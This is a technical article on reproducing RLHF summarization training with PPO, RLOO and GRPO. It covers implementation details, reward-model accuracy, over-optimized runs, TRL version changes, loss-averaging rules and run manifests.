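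With Adam's usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 and an epsilon of 1e-5, PyTorch's first step moves a weight with a gradient of 1e-4 by 0.91 times the learning rate. TensorFlow's first step moves it by 0.24 times the learning rate, so PyTorch's step is almost four times as long. If the gradient stays the same, the two steps differ by only about 2% after a thousand updates. The difference therefore affects the start of training, when the value model is least reliable.

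The two optimizers gave roughly similar results with the smallest GPT-2, but with GPT-2 XL, the largest version, PyTorch's Adam produced spikes in KL, which reached 17.5 in one seed when the target was 6. The program adjusts β to hold the KL at its target, but under the rule that Ziegler and colleagues describe, β can grow by at most 2% per batch. Doubling it therefore takes at least 35 batches, which is too slow to stop a spike that builds within a few updates.

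Once the new program used TensorFlow's formula, its learning curves for the two style tasks were nearly identical to OpenAI's. This is good evidence that the programs do the same thing on these tasks, because many possible errors would have made the curves differ.

An exact match also requires keeping the original's oddities. OpenAI's program gives each GPU process its own seed for sampling but shuffles the prompts with the same seed in every process, which Huang and colleagues believe is a bug. A user who fixes it should record the change, since the run no longer trains on the same data. Some other differences are harmless. When rescaling a batch of rewards, TensorFlow uses the population variance, while PyTorch uses the sample variance by default. This changes the scale by 6% for nine values, but the effect is negligible for the thousands of values in a real batch.

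The post's worked example adds the KL penalty to the reward instead of subtracting it, the same sign error as in the launch post for TRL's RLOO trainer. For a token whose log-probability has risen by 0.635, with β at 0.15, the correct contribution is −0.095, but the example gives +0.095.

This first attempt failed on summarization. One training run took almost four days, cost close to $3,000, and used only about 30% of the GPUs' capacity. The reward went up, but unlike OpenAI's model, this one did not learn to copy well-chosen sentences from the post. Huang and colleagues called the training brittle and left out the summarization tasks.

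### The setup of the 2024 reproduction

In 2024, Huang and colleagues started again with newer models and OpenAI's later summarization experiment, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) had described in much more detail than the earlier one. They preferred summarization to general instruction following because the answers are short and bad summaries are easy to recognize. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, taking each size through the three stages with four seeds. The paper links a log for each of the 36 resulting checkpoints.

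| Stage | Data | Batch | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 116,722 posts with human summaries, one pass | 128 | 3e-6, cosine decay |
| Reward model | 92,858 pairs of summaries, one pass | 64 | 3e-6, cosine decay |
| PPO | 1,000,000 episodes | 512 | 3e-6, linear decay |

PPO ran with a β of 0.05 and the usual clipping range of 0.2. The discount factor was 1, so a reward at the end of a summary counted in full for its first word. With λ at 0.95, the advantages relied mostly on actual rewards and only a little on the value model's later predictions.

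The uniform learning rate of 3e-6 was a deliberate choice. OpenAI had tried at least seven values each for SFT and for the reward model, and its final rate for SFT at 1.3B was 6.35e-5, 21 times as high. With a single rate, others have fewer numbers to copy and don't have to repeat a search, but any given stage may not have run at its best setting.

A million episodes over 116,722 posts come to about 8.6 passes. Huang and colleagues call this reuse of the SFT posts an educated guess at what OpenAI did, but it appears to be wrong. Stiennon and colleagues write in an appendix that they took their PPO prompts from a larger set of 287,790 posts. PPO doesn't require human summaries, so they could include posts whose summaries had failed the quality filter. Setting aside 5% for validation left about 273,000 posts, which reduced the number of passes to 3.7. Repetition does less harm in PPO than in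 SFT because the policy writes new summaries on every pass, but the Pythia policies still saw fewer than half as many different posts.

All three stages need the text prepared in the same way. Each prompt contains the subreddit, the title, the post and the label "TL;DR:", with no space after the colon. The answer starts with a space instead. If a prompt is longer than 512 tokens, the program removes the last paragraph rather than cutting it off mid-sentence. This shortens one example prompt from 519 tokens to 449.

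The length limit of 53 tokens, still TRL's default, also comes from this preparation. OpenAI had kept only human summaries of at most 48 tokens, counted with GPT-2's tokenizer, and the same summaries take up to 53 tokens with Pythia's. Someone who trains a model from another family should recount the tokens with that model's tokenizer.

### Details that decide whether the run works

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details. The table gives those most likely to ruin a run, and one about temperature from the 2023 post. Most of the symptoms follow from how the training works. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of reward whitening and saw the effect of temperature in an informal test.

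| Detail | If it is wrong | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Separate padding and end tokens | SFT skips the end token, and the model does not learn to stop | Summaries run to the length limit |
| Score read at the end token | The program reads an output that nobody trained | Scores around −5 for good and bad summaries alike |
| Dropout switched off | The same text gets different probabilities each time | Ratios differ from 1 before the first update |
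| Prompts padded on the left | The model has to continue after a row of padding tokens | Poor answers to short prompts, normal ones to long prompts |
| Value model started from the reward model | Early advantages are mostly noise | High value loss, unstable first updates |
| Model outputs divided by the sampling temperature | The trainer's probabilities do not match the sampling | KL rises too fast |
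| No reward whitening | Whitening shortens the summaries | Shorter summaries and a lower win rate |

The padding and end tokens cause the most trouble, because a common shortcut in Hugging Face code gives them the same ID. During SFT, the program leaves padding tokens out of the loss, so it leaves out the end token too, and the model never learns when to end a summary.

The shortcut can also make the reward wrong. The reward code locates the end token by finding the first padding token and going back one position. If the two tokens are the same, the first "padding token" is the end token itself, so the code reads the score one position too early. In an example from the paper, the output is 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 at the question mark before it, and between −4 and −7 at most earlier tokens. Because an error of one position can produce a plausible score, the user has to print the token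 where the code reads the score to detect the error.

Some policies fail to finish their summaries even when the tokens are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes regular truncation as a failure in itself, because the reward model was not trained on cut-off answers and scores them unpredictably. Giving such answers a fixed score of −1 avoids this problem, but the size of the penalty depends on the reward model's zero point. Huang and colleagues follow OpenAI in shifting all scores so that the human summaries average 0. Without the shift, human summaries might average 5, and a score of −1 would be a penalty of 6 points instead of 1. The shift does not change the reward model's accuracy, so an accuracy check cannot reveal that it is missing.

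Left padding matters because a model of this type always continues from the last position. A batch contains prompts of different lengths, and padding on the left makes them all end at the same position. Huang and colleagues pad on the right when training the reward model. They compared scores under the two arrangements and found an average difference of 0.0005 for the 6.9B model. A user can repeat this test in a few minutes. A difference of half a point would indicate a mistake in the attention mask, which marks the positions the model should ignore.

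The value model is the same size as the policy and starts as a copy of the reward model. In the 2019 code, it was only an extra output on the policy. Stiennon and colleagues separated the two because updates to the value output could partly destroy the policy's language ability early in training. The textbook describes starting from the reward model as standard and mentions SFT checkpoints with a new output layer as an alternative. Huang and colleagues give reasons for their choice, such as better early gradients, but did not compare the options on TL;DR.

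Whitening rescales a set of numbers to a standard deviation of 1. PPO does this to the advantages and also moves their mean to 0. OpenAI's 2019 code whitened the rewards too, but then restored their original mean:

new reward = (reward − mean) / standard deviation + mean.

If a 30-token summary gets a score of 3 on its last token and there is no KL penalty, its rewards have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.54. After whitening, the last token gets 5.49, and each of the other 29 gets −0.086 instead of 0. Whitening here penalizes each extra token, which may explain why it led to shorter summaries, although Huang and colleagues did not test this. If the standard deviation is above 1, extra tokens get a small positive reward instead. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from whitened runs less often, but the gap mostly disappeared when they were compared with summaries of similar length.

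### How good the reward models were

Anyone reproducing the runs can check the reward model's accuracy before starting PPO. Huang and colleagues measured how often the model gave the higher score to the summary that a person preferred, using pairs outside the training data. The CNN/DM column covers summaries of news articles, which none of the reward models had seen in training. They also compared the reward models with GPT-3.5.

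| Reward model | Agreement with people, TL;DR | Agreement with people, CNN/DM | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.628 | 0.627 | About 0.4 |
| 2.8B | 0.669 | 0.665 | 0.726 |
| 6.9B | 0.689 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

The reward model's accuracy of 0.689 is only slightly below the rate at which people agree with each other. Stiennon and colleagues report that two labelers chose the same summary in 72% of cases in the training data. On news summaries, OpenAI's reward models reached 62.4% at 1.3B and 66.5% at 6.7B, close to the Pythia figures, although the two groups may not have used exactly the same pairs.

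Reward model accuracy on TL;DR varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.002 at 1B and 0.004 at 6.9B. A new 1B reward model that scores 0.60 on the same data is therefore far outside the normal range, and it is worth looking for a mistake before starting PPO.

This holds only for the complete validation set. OpenAI collected its labels in numbered batches, and the same 1B models scored 0.508 on batch 11, which is about chance, and 0.771 on batch 13. One reason is that the validation set compares summaries from 241 pairs of models, while the training set covers only 47. According to the readme of *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), OpenAI trained the final reward models on batches 3 to 10 and used the later batches mainly for evaluation. It also set aside separate posts for choosing between models (`valid1`) and for the final evaluation (`valid2`). On `valid2`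 alone, the accuracies are 0.621, 0.669 and 0.688.

Huang and colleagues were also puzzled by how the reward models' accuracy varied with the labelers' confidence, which was recorded on a scale from 1 to 9. The models were very accurate at 9 but even more accurate at 1, which the paper treats as very low confidence.

| Recorded confidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
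| Accuracy, 6.9B | 0.795 | 0.718 | 0.674 | 0.589 | 0.581 | 0.655 | 0.704 | 0.765 |

OpenAI's description of the scale probably explains this. Labelers used nine points to express which summary was better and how sure they were. A 1 would then mean that the first summary is clearly better and a 9 that the second one is. Accuracy is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends, and the table has no 5, the point at which neither summary is better. Anyone who keeps only pairs with a confidence of 7 or more to get cleaner data would throw away half of the clearest judgments.

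### PPO results and the two failed 1B runs

Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare each policy's summaries with the human ones from the dataset. The win rate rose with model size, and the best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of its comparisons. Both the 2.8B and the 6.9B models beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

At 1B, two of the four seeds failed. These are the over-optimized runs whose summaries have no spaces between words. They ended at a KL of about 50 and 85 and won less than 20% of their comparisons. A summary has at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 85 is at least 1.6 per token. This means the policy gave its tokens about five times the probability that the SFT model gave them, as a geometric mean. Yet these two runs scored highest of the 1B runs on the objective that training maximizes.

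The 1B reward models' validation accuracy did not predict which runs would collapse, since it was almost the same across seeds. The validation pairs consist of ordinary summaries, but a policy trained to maximize the reward model's score produces summaries outside that range. The 1B reward models' low agreement with GPT-3.5 is consistent with this failure but does not prove its cause, because the agreement figure is averaged over seeds, including the two whose runs succeeded.

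Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had seen the same effect. They trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, each with a different β, and asked people to compare their summaries with the human ones. As the policies moved away from the SFT model, quality first improved and then fell, until a higher reward model score meant a worse summary. Their main runs used a β of 0.05 and did not fail, but the Pythia runs show that this value does not guarantee success with another model and another reward model. Ziegler and colleagues had noticed in 2019 that runs with the same β but different seeds can end at quite different KL values, so they adjusted β during training.

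*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a 1.3B model trained with PPO learned to write empty lines, random characters and incomplete word endings. KL and reward both rose sharply. A later run avoided this but learned slowly, and its summaries did not improve. The reward model was prone to overfitting, so the policy's small size is not the only possible explanation.

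The choice of a final model can make matters worse. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, an earlier open attempt at TL;DR, trained PPO on the prompts of the development set and then selected the model with the highest mean reward on the same set. This rule would probably pick a failed run from the four 1B runs by Huang and colleagues. It is safer to read some samples from every seed, set a KL limit in advance, and choose between the remaining checkpoints with a judge that was not used in training.

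### Length and the choice of judge

PPO made the summaries longer, and longer summaries win more comparisons, so the improvement could come partly from length. Huang and colleagues grouped the summaries by their length relative to the human one and compared the models within each group. The PPO models beat the SFT models at every length, so length does not explain the whole gain. The PPO models' win rate still rose with length, either because GPT-3.5 favors long summaries or because longer summaries are better, since they cover more of the post. This experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

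OpenAI estimated that, for its own models, length explains about a third of the gap between PPO and SFT at 6.7B. Adjusting for length lowered the PPO model's win rate by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. The bias toward longer summaries begins in the reward model, so a policy trained against it is rewarded for extra words. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary. When an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

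The GPT-3.5 judge compared two summaries of each post on accuracy, coverage and coherence. Huang and colleagues randomized the order of the summaries because language models tend to favor one position. They collected no human ratings of their own, so the 80% reflects GPT-3.5's preferences. In the benchmark results for TRL's RLOO trainer, changing the judge moved both rates by 13 points, which suggests how much can depend on the choice of judge.

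In one of the printed samples, a Reddit user writes that his mother woke him with a loud television and he took revenge by playing music so loudly that the walls shook. The 1B PPO model's summary wrongly says his mother made the noise that shook the walls, but the 6.9B reward model scores it 1.33, almost the same as the accurate human summary's 1.34. Anyone who uses these checkpoints in a study of honesty or accuracy should check the summaries' facts separately, because the training did not reliably reward accuracy.

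### How close the reproduction comes to the original

The 2024 work is a reimplementation, as defined above. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's posts and human preference labels, but with new code and different base models. Most of the other conditions also differed.

| | Stiennon and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | GPT-3 style, 1.3B and 6.7B | Pythia, 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B |
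| PPO learning rate | 1.5e-5 and 7e-6 | 3e-6 |
| PPO batch | 512 and 256 | 512 |
| PPO prompts | About 273,000 posts | 116,722 posts |
| Reward model | Best of 3 to 10 seeds | Results from all four seeds |
| Judge | People | GPT-3.5 |
| Win rate against human summaries | 61% at 1.3B, about 70% at 6.7B | Nearly 80% for the best 6.9B model |

With so many differences, the percentages in the last row cannot be compared. Pythia 6.9B's 80%, as judged by GPT-3.5, does not show that it is better than OpenAI's 6.7B model, which OpenAI never released for a direct test. Both sets of runs do show that PPO improves on SFT and that larger models do better at every stage. Because these results held despite changes in code, base model, learning rate and judge, they are unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of OpenAI's program. They do not establish how firmly four seeds support a comparison between two particular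 models.

If the Pythia runs had failed at every size, nobody could have told whether the problem lay in OpenAI's paper, the new code or the base model because, unlike in 2023, there was no original training program to run for comparison.

The 2024 runs are much easier to repeat than OpenAI's. Hugging Face hosts the models in nine repositories, one for each size and stage. Each repository holds four seeds, so a user has to select the right revision instead of loading the default. The prepared data exist in at least five versions, with time stamps between 5 and 11 January 2024 in their names, and a rerun has to use the version named in the log.

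Most users download only the starting checkpoints. In a listing from June 2026, the 1B SFT model had about 2,290 downloads and the 1B reward model 1,980, while the finished 1B policy had 3. TRL's benchmark also uses these starting checkpoints. Other papers use the same model and task. For example, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Pythia 1B and TL;DR to test a way of learning rewards from example summaries alone. The 1B reward model led to two failures in four runs. When several papers share it, their results are not independent, and a weakness in it can appear in all of them.

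## Fixing versions, settings and defaults

The Pythia starting checkpoints have been public since 2024, but TRL, the library used to train them, has changed a great deal. Hugging Face has replaced and moved its PPO trainer, rewritten the RLOO trainer and reorganized the example scripts. An old command may therefore fail on a current installation or, worse, run a different experiment without any warning.

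### Two experiments called `train_rloo.py`

A script can keep its name while its dataset and reward change, as happened with the quick start in Hugging Face's RLOO documentation. In a copy from October 2025, the script trains a small chat model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward is the number of different characters in the answer, so "The cat sat." earns 9 points. In the documentation for version 1.9.0, from 2026, the file name, launch command and model are the same, but the prompts are mathematics problems from the DeepMath-103K dataset and the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Neither script resembles the RLOO benchmark of 2024, which used Reddit posts and a reward model.

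The same KL coefficient has a very different effect in the two scripts. At β = 0.05, a KL of 20 subtracts 1 point from the reward. One extra character in the answer can offset that in the 2025 script, but in the newer script 1 point is the full reward for a correct answer.

The default way of running vLLM also changed. In October 2025, a script that turned on vLLM and left its other vLLM settings at their defaults needed a separate server with its own GPUs. In version 1.9.0, the same script runs vLLM on the training GPUs. A user with eight GPUs who used to reserve one for the server might now train on all eight. With 4 answers per GPU, the batch would grow from 28 to 32, and each GPU would have less free memory.

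Even the definition of a logged metric can change between versions. The 2025 documentation defines `reward_std` as the average of the standard deviations within each prompt's group of answers, while the 1.9.0 documentation defines it as the standard deviation over the full batch. If all four answers to one prompt are correct and all four to another are wrong, the old value is 0 and the new one is 0.53 (as a sample standard deviation). RLOO learns nothing from these two prompts, because all answers within each group get the same reward. The old metric shows this, but in a newer log the reader has to check `frac_reward_zero_std`, the share of samples whose group has no spread in reward.

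PPO has changed more than once:

| TRL version | Change |
|---|---|
| 0.12, late 2024 | The rewritten trainer `PPOv2Trainer` takes over the name `PPOTrainer`, and the older trainer of that name disappears. The argument `tokenizer` becomes `processing_class`. |
| Before the 2026 reorganization | PPO is in the module `trl.experimental`, and its scripts are in `examples/scripts/ppo/`. |
| 1.12.0, 2026 | Each example has its own folder. The list still includes `ppo_tldr`. |
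| 1.13.0, 2026 | The list contains no PPO example. |

Before version 0.12 removed the old trainer, the user's script generated and scored the answers and passed them to the trainer one batch at a time. The current trainer runs the whole loop, so a script written for the old one stops with an error, which at least alerts the user.

The later moves affect the TL;DR benchmark. Hugging Face's older list of examples gives the path `examples/scripts/ppo/ppo_tldr.py`, and the list for version 1.12.0 puts the example in its own folder. The next list omits the example, although the trainer itself may still exist. Someone who needs a PPO run on this task with recent software but doesn't have to match the 2024 log could use version 1.12.0.

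### What a version number promises

Hugging Face's announcement *TRL v1.0* (31 March 2026) describes a library that began as research code and now has clearer expectations around stability. According to a summary on the site halfbuilt, the trainers for SFT, DPO (a preference method without reinforcement learning), GRPO, RLOO and reward models follow strict semantic versioning, which means only a change in the first version number may break existing code. The PPO trainer has no such protection. The project's readme, *A comprehensive library to post-train foundation models*, warns that anything in `trl.experimental` may change or disappear in any release without notice.

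By October 2026, TRL's documentation had reached version 1.13.0, thirteen minor versions in about six months. A paper that reports only "TRL 1" therefore does not identify which release it used.

Semantic versioning also guarantees only that code will still run, not that it will give the same results. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, version 0.26.2, a pre-1.0 patch release that changes only the third version number, overwrites the generation defaults that come with a model. Those defaults might restrict sampling to the 20 most probable tokens. If a trainer leaves that setting unspecified, the policy samples from 20 tokens before the patch and possibly from the full vocabulary after it, even though the script is unchanged.

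TRL's installation instructions make it easy to mix versions. The install command on PyPI contains no version number, so it fetches the latest release. To get the examples, users clone the code repository, which gives them the newest development code by default. An example script may then expect functions or defaults that the installed release doesn't have. It is safer to choose a release first and then check out the matching tag in the repository.

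TRL's developers also duplicate code on purpose. According to halfbuilt, the RLOO and GRPO trainers are copies of each other almost line for line. Each correction has to be made separately in both, so a release note about GRPO may not apply to an RLOO run.

### What "GRPO" leaves open

Two runs can use the same algorithm, data and model and still optimize different objectives. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) lists such differences between training libraries. It counts five incompatible GRPO variants in TRL's configuration file and concludes that two papers are not comparable if they report only that they trained "with GRPO".

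The count of five is too low, because the options come from two settings that together allow eight combinations. Four of the five are values of one setting, the rule for averaging the loss: `grpo`, `dr_grpo`, `dapo` and `bnpo`. The fifth, `importance_sampling_level`, is a separate setting that controls whether PPO's probability ratio applies to each token or to the whole answer. The name of the trainer class doesn't identify the algorithm either, since Hugging Face's list of examples includes one that trains with another named method, GSPO, through TRL's `GRPOTrainer`.

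The averaging rule is needed because answers differ in length. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, write the common rules in one notation. With G answers of lengths L(1) to L(G), the weight of each token in answer i is

- by answer (original GRPO): 1 / (G · L(i))
- by token (DAPO): 1 / (L(1) + … + L(G))
- by a constant M (Dr. GRPO, a variant meant to remove length bias): 1 / (G · M)

If a batch has one answer of 10 tokens and one of 100, averaging by answer gives each token in the short answer a weight of 1 / (2 × 10) = 0.05 and each token in the long one 1 / (2 × 100) = 0.005. Averaging by token gives every token a weight of 1 / 110 ≈ 0.0091. The table also includes a rule from verl that sums the token losses in each answer, then averages over answers.

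| Rule | Token in short answer | Token in long answer | Whole short answer | Whole long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By answer | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By token | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| By a constant of 512 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | 0.0098 | 0.098 |
| verl, `seq-mean-token-sum` | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |

Suppose two answers are wrong, one ten times as long as the other, and each has an advantage of −1. When the program averages by answer, each token of the long answer receives a tenth of the penalty per token of the short one, so the policy can weaken the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. Averaging by token removes this effect, but the long answer then has ten times as much influence on the update as the short one.

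The lower three rows differ only by a constant factor for this batch. Adam largely cancels such factors, so the learning curves may look alike. But verl's sum gives weights 55 times as large as averaging by token does. This factor is the average length of the two answers, so it grows if answers get longer during training. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a fixed size, then also affects the runs differently.

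No rule is best in every respect. He and colleagues show that with GRPO's and DAPO's rules the expected gradient shrinks as answers get longer, which slows learning late in a run. Dr. GRPO's rule avoids this, but averaging by answer gives less noise relative to the size of the gradient. In the example, this relative noise is 74% higher with either of the other two rules. The calculation assumes that the variance of an answer's gradient grows in proportion to the answer's length, which He and colleagues confirmed on 128 answers to one mathematics question.

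TRL's `bnpo` loss averages by token, but only over the answers that one GPU processes together. For example, if two answers of 10 and 100 tokens are on the same GPU, each token has a weight of about 0.0091. If they are on different GPUs, each GPU averages over its own answer, and the weights are 0.05 per token for the shorter answer and 0.005 for the longer one. Spreading the same batch over more GPUs can therefore change the loss even when the configuration file stays the same.

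The practical effect of this choice is harder to establish. Masters and colleagues cite a gain of 7.3 points for Dr. GRPO on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 and attribute it to the averaging rule alone. But Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, as He and colleagues note. The comparison model also came from another group, and 7.3 points is about two of the competition's 30 problems. In a cleaner test, He and colleagues put their own averaging rule into DAPO, and a 3B model reached an accuracy of 0.866 on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, after 375 steps instead of 1,000. They were testing their own method and may have chosen a favorable case, but the result shows that this setting alone can change a learning curve considerably.

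Libraries also differ in how they handle errors in the reward function. According to Masters and colleagues, Verifiers, Prime Intellect's library for training environments, assigns a reward of 0. If three answers to a prompt are correct and the reward function crashes on the fourth, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The fourth answer then gets an advantage of −0.75 relative to the group mean, although nobody knows whether it was wrong. If the library dropped that answer instead, the other three would have advantages of 0. Masters and colleagues contrast this with TRL, which records a missing reward as an undefined value. But TRL then sums the values from all reward functions, skipping undefined ones, so if the only reward function returns nothing, the sum is also 0.

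Masters and colleagues also claim that the defaults for averaging, for filtering out groups without spread and for the clipping range all differ between TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. They don't give the values, so users have to look them up for their own versions. The quickest way is to compare resolved configurations, which contain every value in force after the program has applied its defaults:

1. Install the two versions, or the two libraries, in separate environments.
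2. Build the configuration in each from the same arguments and save it to a file.
3. Compare the files line by line.

Comparing the configurations of two TRL versions takes minutes. It would have revealed the new vLLM default, but not the new definition of `reward_std`, because that definition is in the code, not the configuration. Setting names differ between libraries, so a user comparing two libraries has to match the settings by hand.

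OpenRLHF's users face this matching problem within one library. According to OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, version 0.10.2 groups all options under prefixes such as `--actor` and `--reward`, and no longer accepts old ones such as `--pretrain`. An old command stops with an error. The risk is that a user who then translates thirty options by hand will forget one, and the program will use its own default instead.

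### When a dependency changes the result

The training library relies on dozens of other packages, so fixing its version alone is not enough. The generation engine deserves the most attention because it produces the data the policy learns from.

Masters and colleagues list an issue from OpenRLHF's tracker in which reward curves diverged between vLLM 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 with the same seed. The issue is a reason to be careful with version changes, but it is weak evidence that the update caused the divergence, since a shared seed does not guarantee identical runs. Showing that the update was responsible would take at least two runs with each version, and clearly larger differences between versions than between runs of the same version.

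When the developers of PipelineRL, ServiceNow's training library, moved from vLLM's V0 engine to its successor, V1, their first V1 run produced a clearly different reward curve. *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) attributes this partly to V1's default of returning log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before applying the sampling temperature and other adjustments. PipelineRL needed the probabilities after those adjustments, because the engine samples from them.

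A choice between two tokens with raw outputs of 2 and 0 shows the size of this error. The raw probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and at a temperature of 0.7 they become 0.95 and 0.05. If the policy samples the second token, the trainer computes 0.054 for it while the engine returns 0.119. PPO's ratio is then 0.46 before the first update, far outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. At a temperature of 1, with no other adjustments, the two kinds of probability are identical, so a test at that temperature would not reveal the problem.

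The fix is a single setting, `logprobs-mode=processed_logprobs`. *vLLM V0 to V1* reports that the developers also had to compute the model's last layer in 32-bit precision before the new curve followed the old one. They first suspected that the training objective needed an extra correction term. Adding one might have hidden the fault, and the run would then have used a different objective from the original.

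A plausible entry in the release notes is only a possible explanation for a changed result until someone reverses the change and sees the old result return. In a vLLM forum thread, *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a user reported worse rewards after an update. A reply suggested the cause was a change in when the engine records its log-probabilities. The user moved that step back to its old place and got the same poor reward curve.

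Sometimes nobody can run this test because the original settings are gone. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose tokens that the full model accepts or rejects. In an early run, the acceptance rate was about 0.283. In a later run with the same base model and draft model, on version 0.5.12.post1 of the generation engine SGLang, it was about 0.0005, and no error message appeared.

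Verma does not claim that the new engine version caused this. Some of the first run's launch flags could not be recovered, so they may have differed too, and he calls the case a warning about reproducibility. According to a caption in the same chapter, only a dependency changed, but nobody can know that without the flags. The figures also concern speed. When speculative decoding works correctly, a rejected proposal slows generation but does not change the policy's output, so a low acceptance rate alone would not produce a different model.

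Verma's other case is AutoAWQ, a library for compressing models to 4 bits per weight, which its developers have archived. It no longer works with version 4.57 of Transformers, and one of its GPU routines produces invalid numbers. Results that depend on it can only be repeated in an old environment, if someone has kept one.

### A manifest for one run

A manifest is a short file that records what produced a run. Verma attaches one to every checkpoint and links each field to a failure it would have caught. His example is a good starting point, but it omits the launch command and the hardware. It also gives verl's version as "0.5.x", although elsewhere he advises recording the exact patch version.

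The following manifest describes a run with the RLOO trainer. The hashes are invented and shortened, and a real manifest needs them in full.

```yaml
code:
  commit: 3f9c2a7e              # repository that contains train_rloo.py
  uncommitted_changes: none
packages:
  trl: 1.9.0
  lock_file_sha256: 51d20c8e
container_digest: sha256:9b307fa1
command: accelerate launch --num_processes 8 train_rloo.py
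resolved_config:
  file_sha256: c4417e90
  beta: 0.05
  num_generations: 4
  temperature: 1.0
  use_vllm: true
  vllm_mode: colocate
  answers_per_update: 256       # 8 GPUs x 8 answers x 4 accumulation steps
model:
  name: Qwen/Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct
  revision: a81e6d35
  chat_template_sha256: 07bd94f2
data:
  name: trl-lib/DeepMath-103K
  revision: e29f5b60
  filter: none
hardware: 8 x H100 80 GB, one node, driver 570.124.06
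seeds: {trainer: 42, data_order: 42, generation: 42}
```

| Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Code commit | Running another experiment under the same file name |
| Lock file | A fresh installation that fetches a newer vLLM or Transformers |
| Container digest | Changed system libraries, and packages that no longer install |
| Full command | Lost flags, as in Verma's speed measurement |
| Resolved configuration | New defaults, and an averaging rule that nobody wrote down |
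| Model revision and template | Different starting weights or differently formatted prompts |
| Data revision and filter | Training on a corrected, reordered or shortened dataset |
| Hardware | A batch that changes with the number of GPUs, and number formats that the GPU does not support |
| Seeds | Mistaking a run with another seed for an exact rerun |

The lock file lists the exact version of every Python package, including those installed only because other packages need them. It does not cover system libraries, so the manifest also identifies the container, a packaged copy of the whole software environment. The manifest gives the container's digest, a hash of its contents, because the owner of a name such as "latest" or "v2" can attach it to a new container at any time. The GPU driver is outside the container, so it has to appear under hardware.

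Since version 0.12, TRL has included a command, `trl env`, that prints the platform, the GPUs and the versions of the main packages. The sample output from that release does not include vLLM, and it lists Transformers as "4.47.0.dev0". All development versions between two releases share that label, so only the commit identifies the code.

Hardware can also change the number format of a run without notice. Verma planned an experiment with NVFP4, a 4-bit format that needs Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. On an H100, vLLM converts NVFP4 weights to 16 bits when it loads them, so a 32B model takes 64 GB instead of about 16 GB (Verma's figure of 5 GB is too low for 4 bits per weight). He ran the experiment with another 4-bit format, but the files kept "nvfp4" in their names. The resolved configuration would have shown the correct format.

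The training program should write the manifest at launch and save it in the same folder as the checkpoints, because a person filling it in later would have to rely on memory for details that are easy to forget. Its values should come from the running program, because a command-line option or launcher may have overridden the configuration file in the repository. The chat template turns a conversation into the text that the model reads. Verma hashes that text rather than the template file, because two programs can fill in the same template differently. Comparing the hashes exposes any difference before training begins.

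When a rerun gives a different result, the user should first compare the manifests of the two runs. If there are several differences, the user should reverse them one at a time, starting with the generation engine and the resolved configuration. If the manifests match, the cause may be run-to-run variation or something that neither manifest records.

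## Testing that the trainer computes what it claims

A manifest identifies the code that ran, but that code may contain mistakes. Users find a mistake at once if it crashes the program. Other mistakes let the run finish with normal-looking curves but leave an error in the checkpoint. A few short tests on a small model will find many of these.

### Why a faulty trainer still shows a rising reward

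The reward rises as long as the updates point roughly in the right direction. Suppose a bug reverses the sign of the advantage for a random fifth of the answers. The average gradient is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one. Adam largely cancels such constant factors, so the policy still learns, but with more noise. The learning curve looks ordinary unless there is a correct run to compare it with.

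A fault in the KL penalty can even make the reward curve look better. If the penalty has no effect, nothing stops the policy from exploiting the reward model, and the score may rise faster than in a correct run.

The loss is no more informative. As in PPO, the advantages cancel out, and a reply in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* explains that if GRPO uses each batch for only one update, only β times the KL remains, which is close to 0 at the start. In the run discussed there, the gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, so the weights were changing. However, the advantages cancel only if the trainer averages the loss by answer. If it averages by token, a 10-token answer with an advantage of 1 and a 100-token answer with an advantage of −1 give a loss of 0.82 even when the trainer is working correctly.

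### Documented silent faults

GRPO estimates its KL term from tokens that a slightly older version of the policy sampled. TRL can correct for this by multiplying each token's estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes an error in this correction, which it identifies as TRL pull request 6594. With the setting `importance_sampling_level="sequence"`, TRL used one average ratio for the whole answer. If an answer has two tokens with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, the average is 1, so the first token's KL term gets twice its proper weight and the second's gets two thirds. A contributor noticed the error while comparing the code with DeepSeek's published formula.

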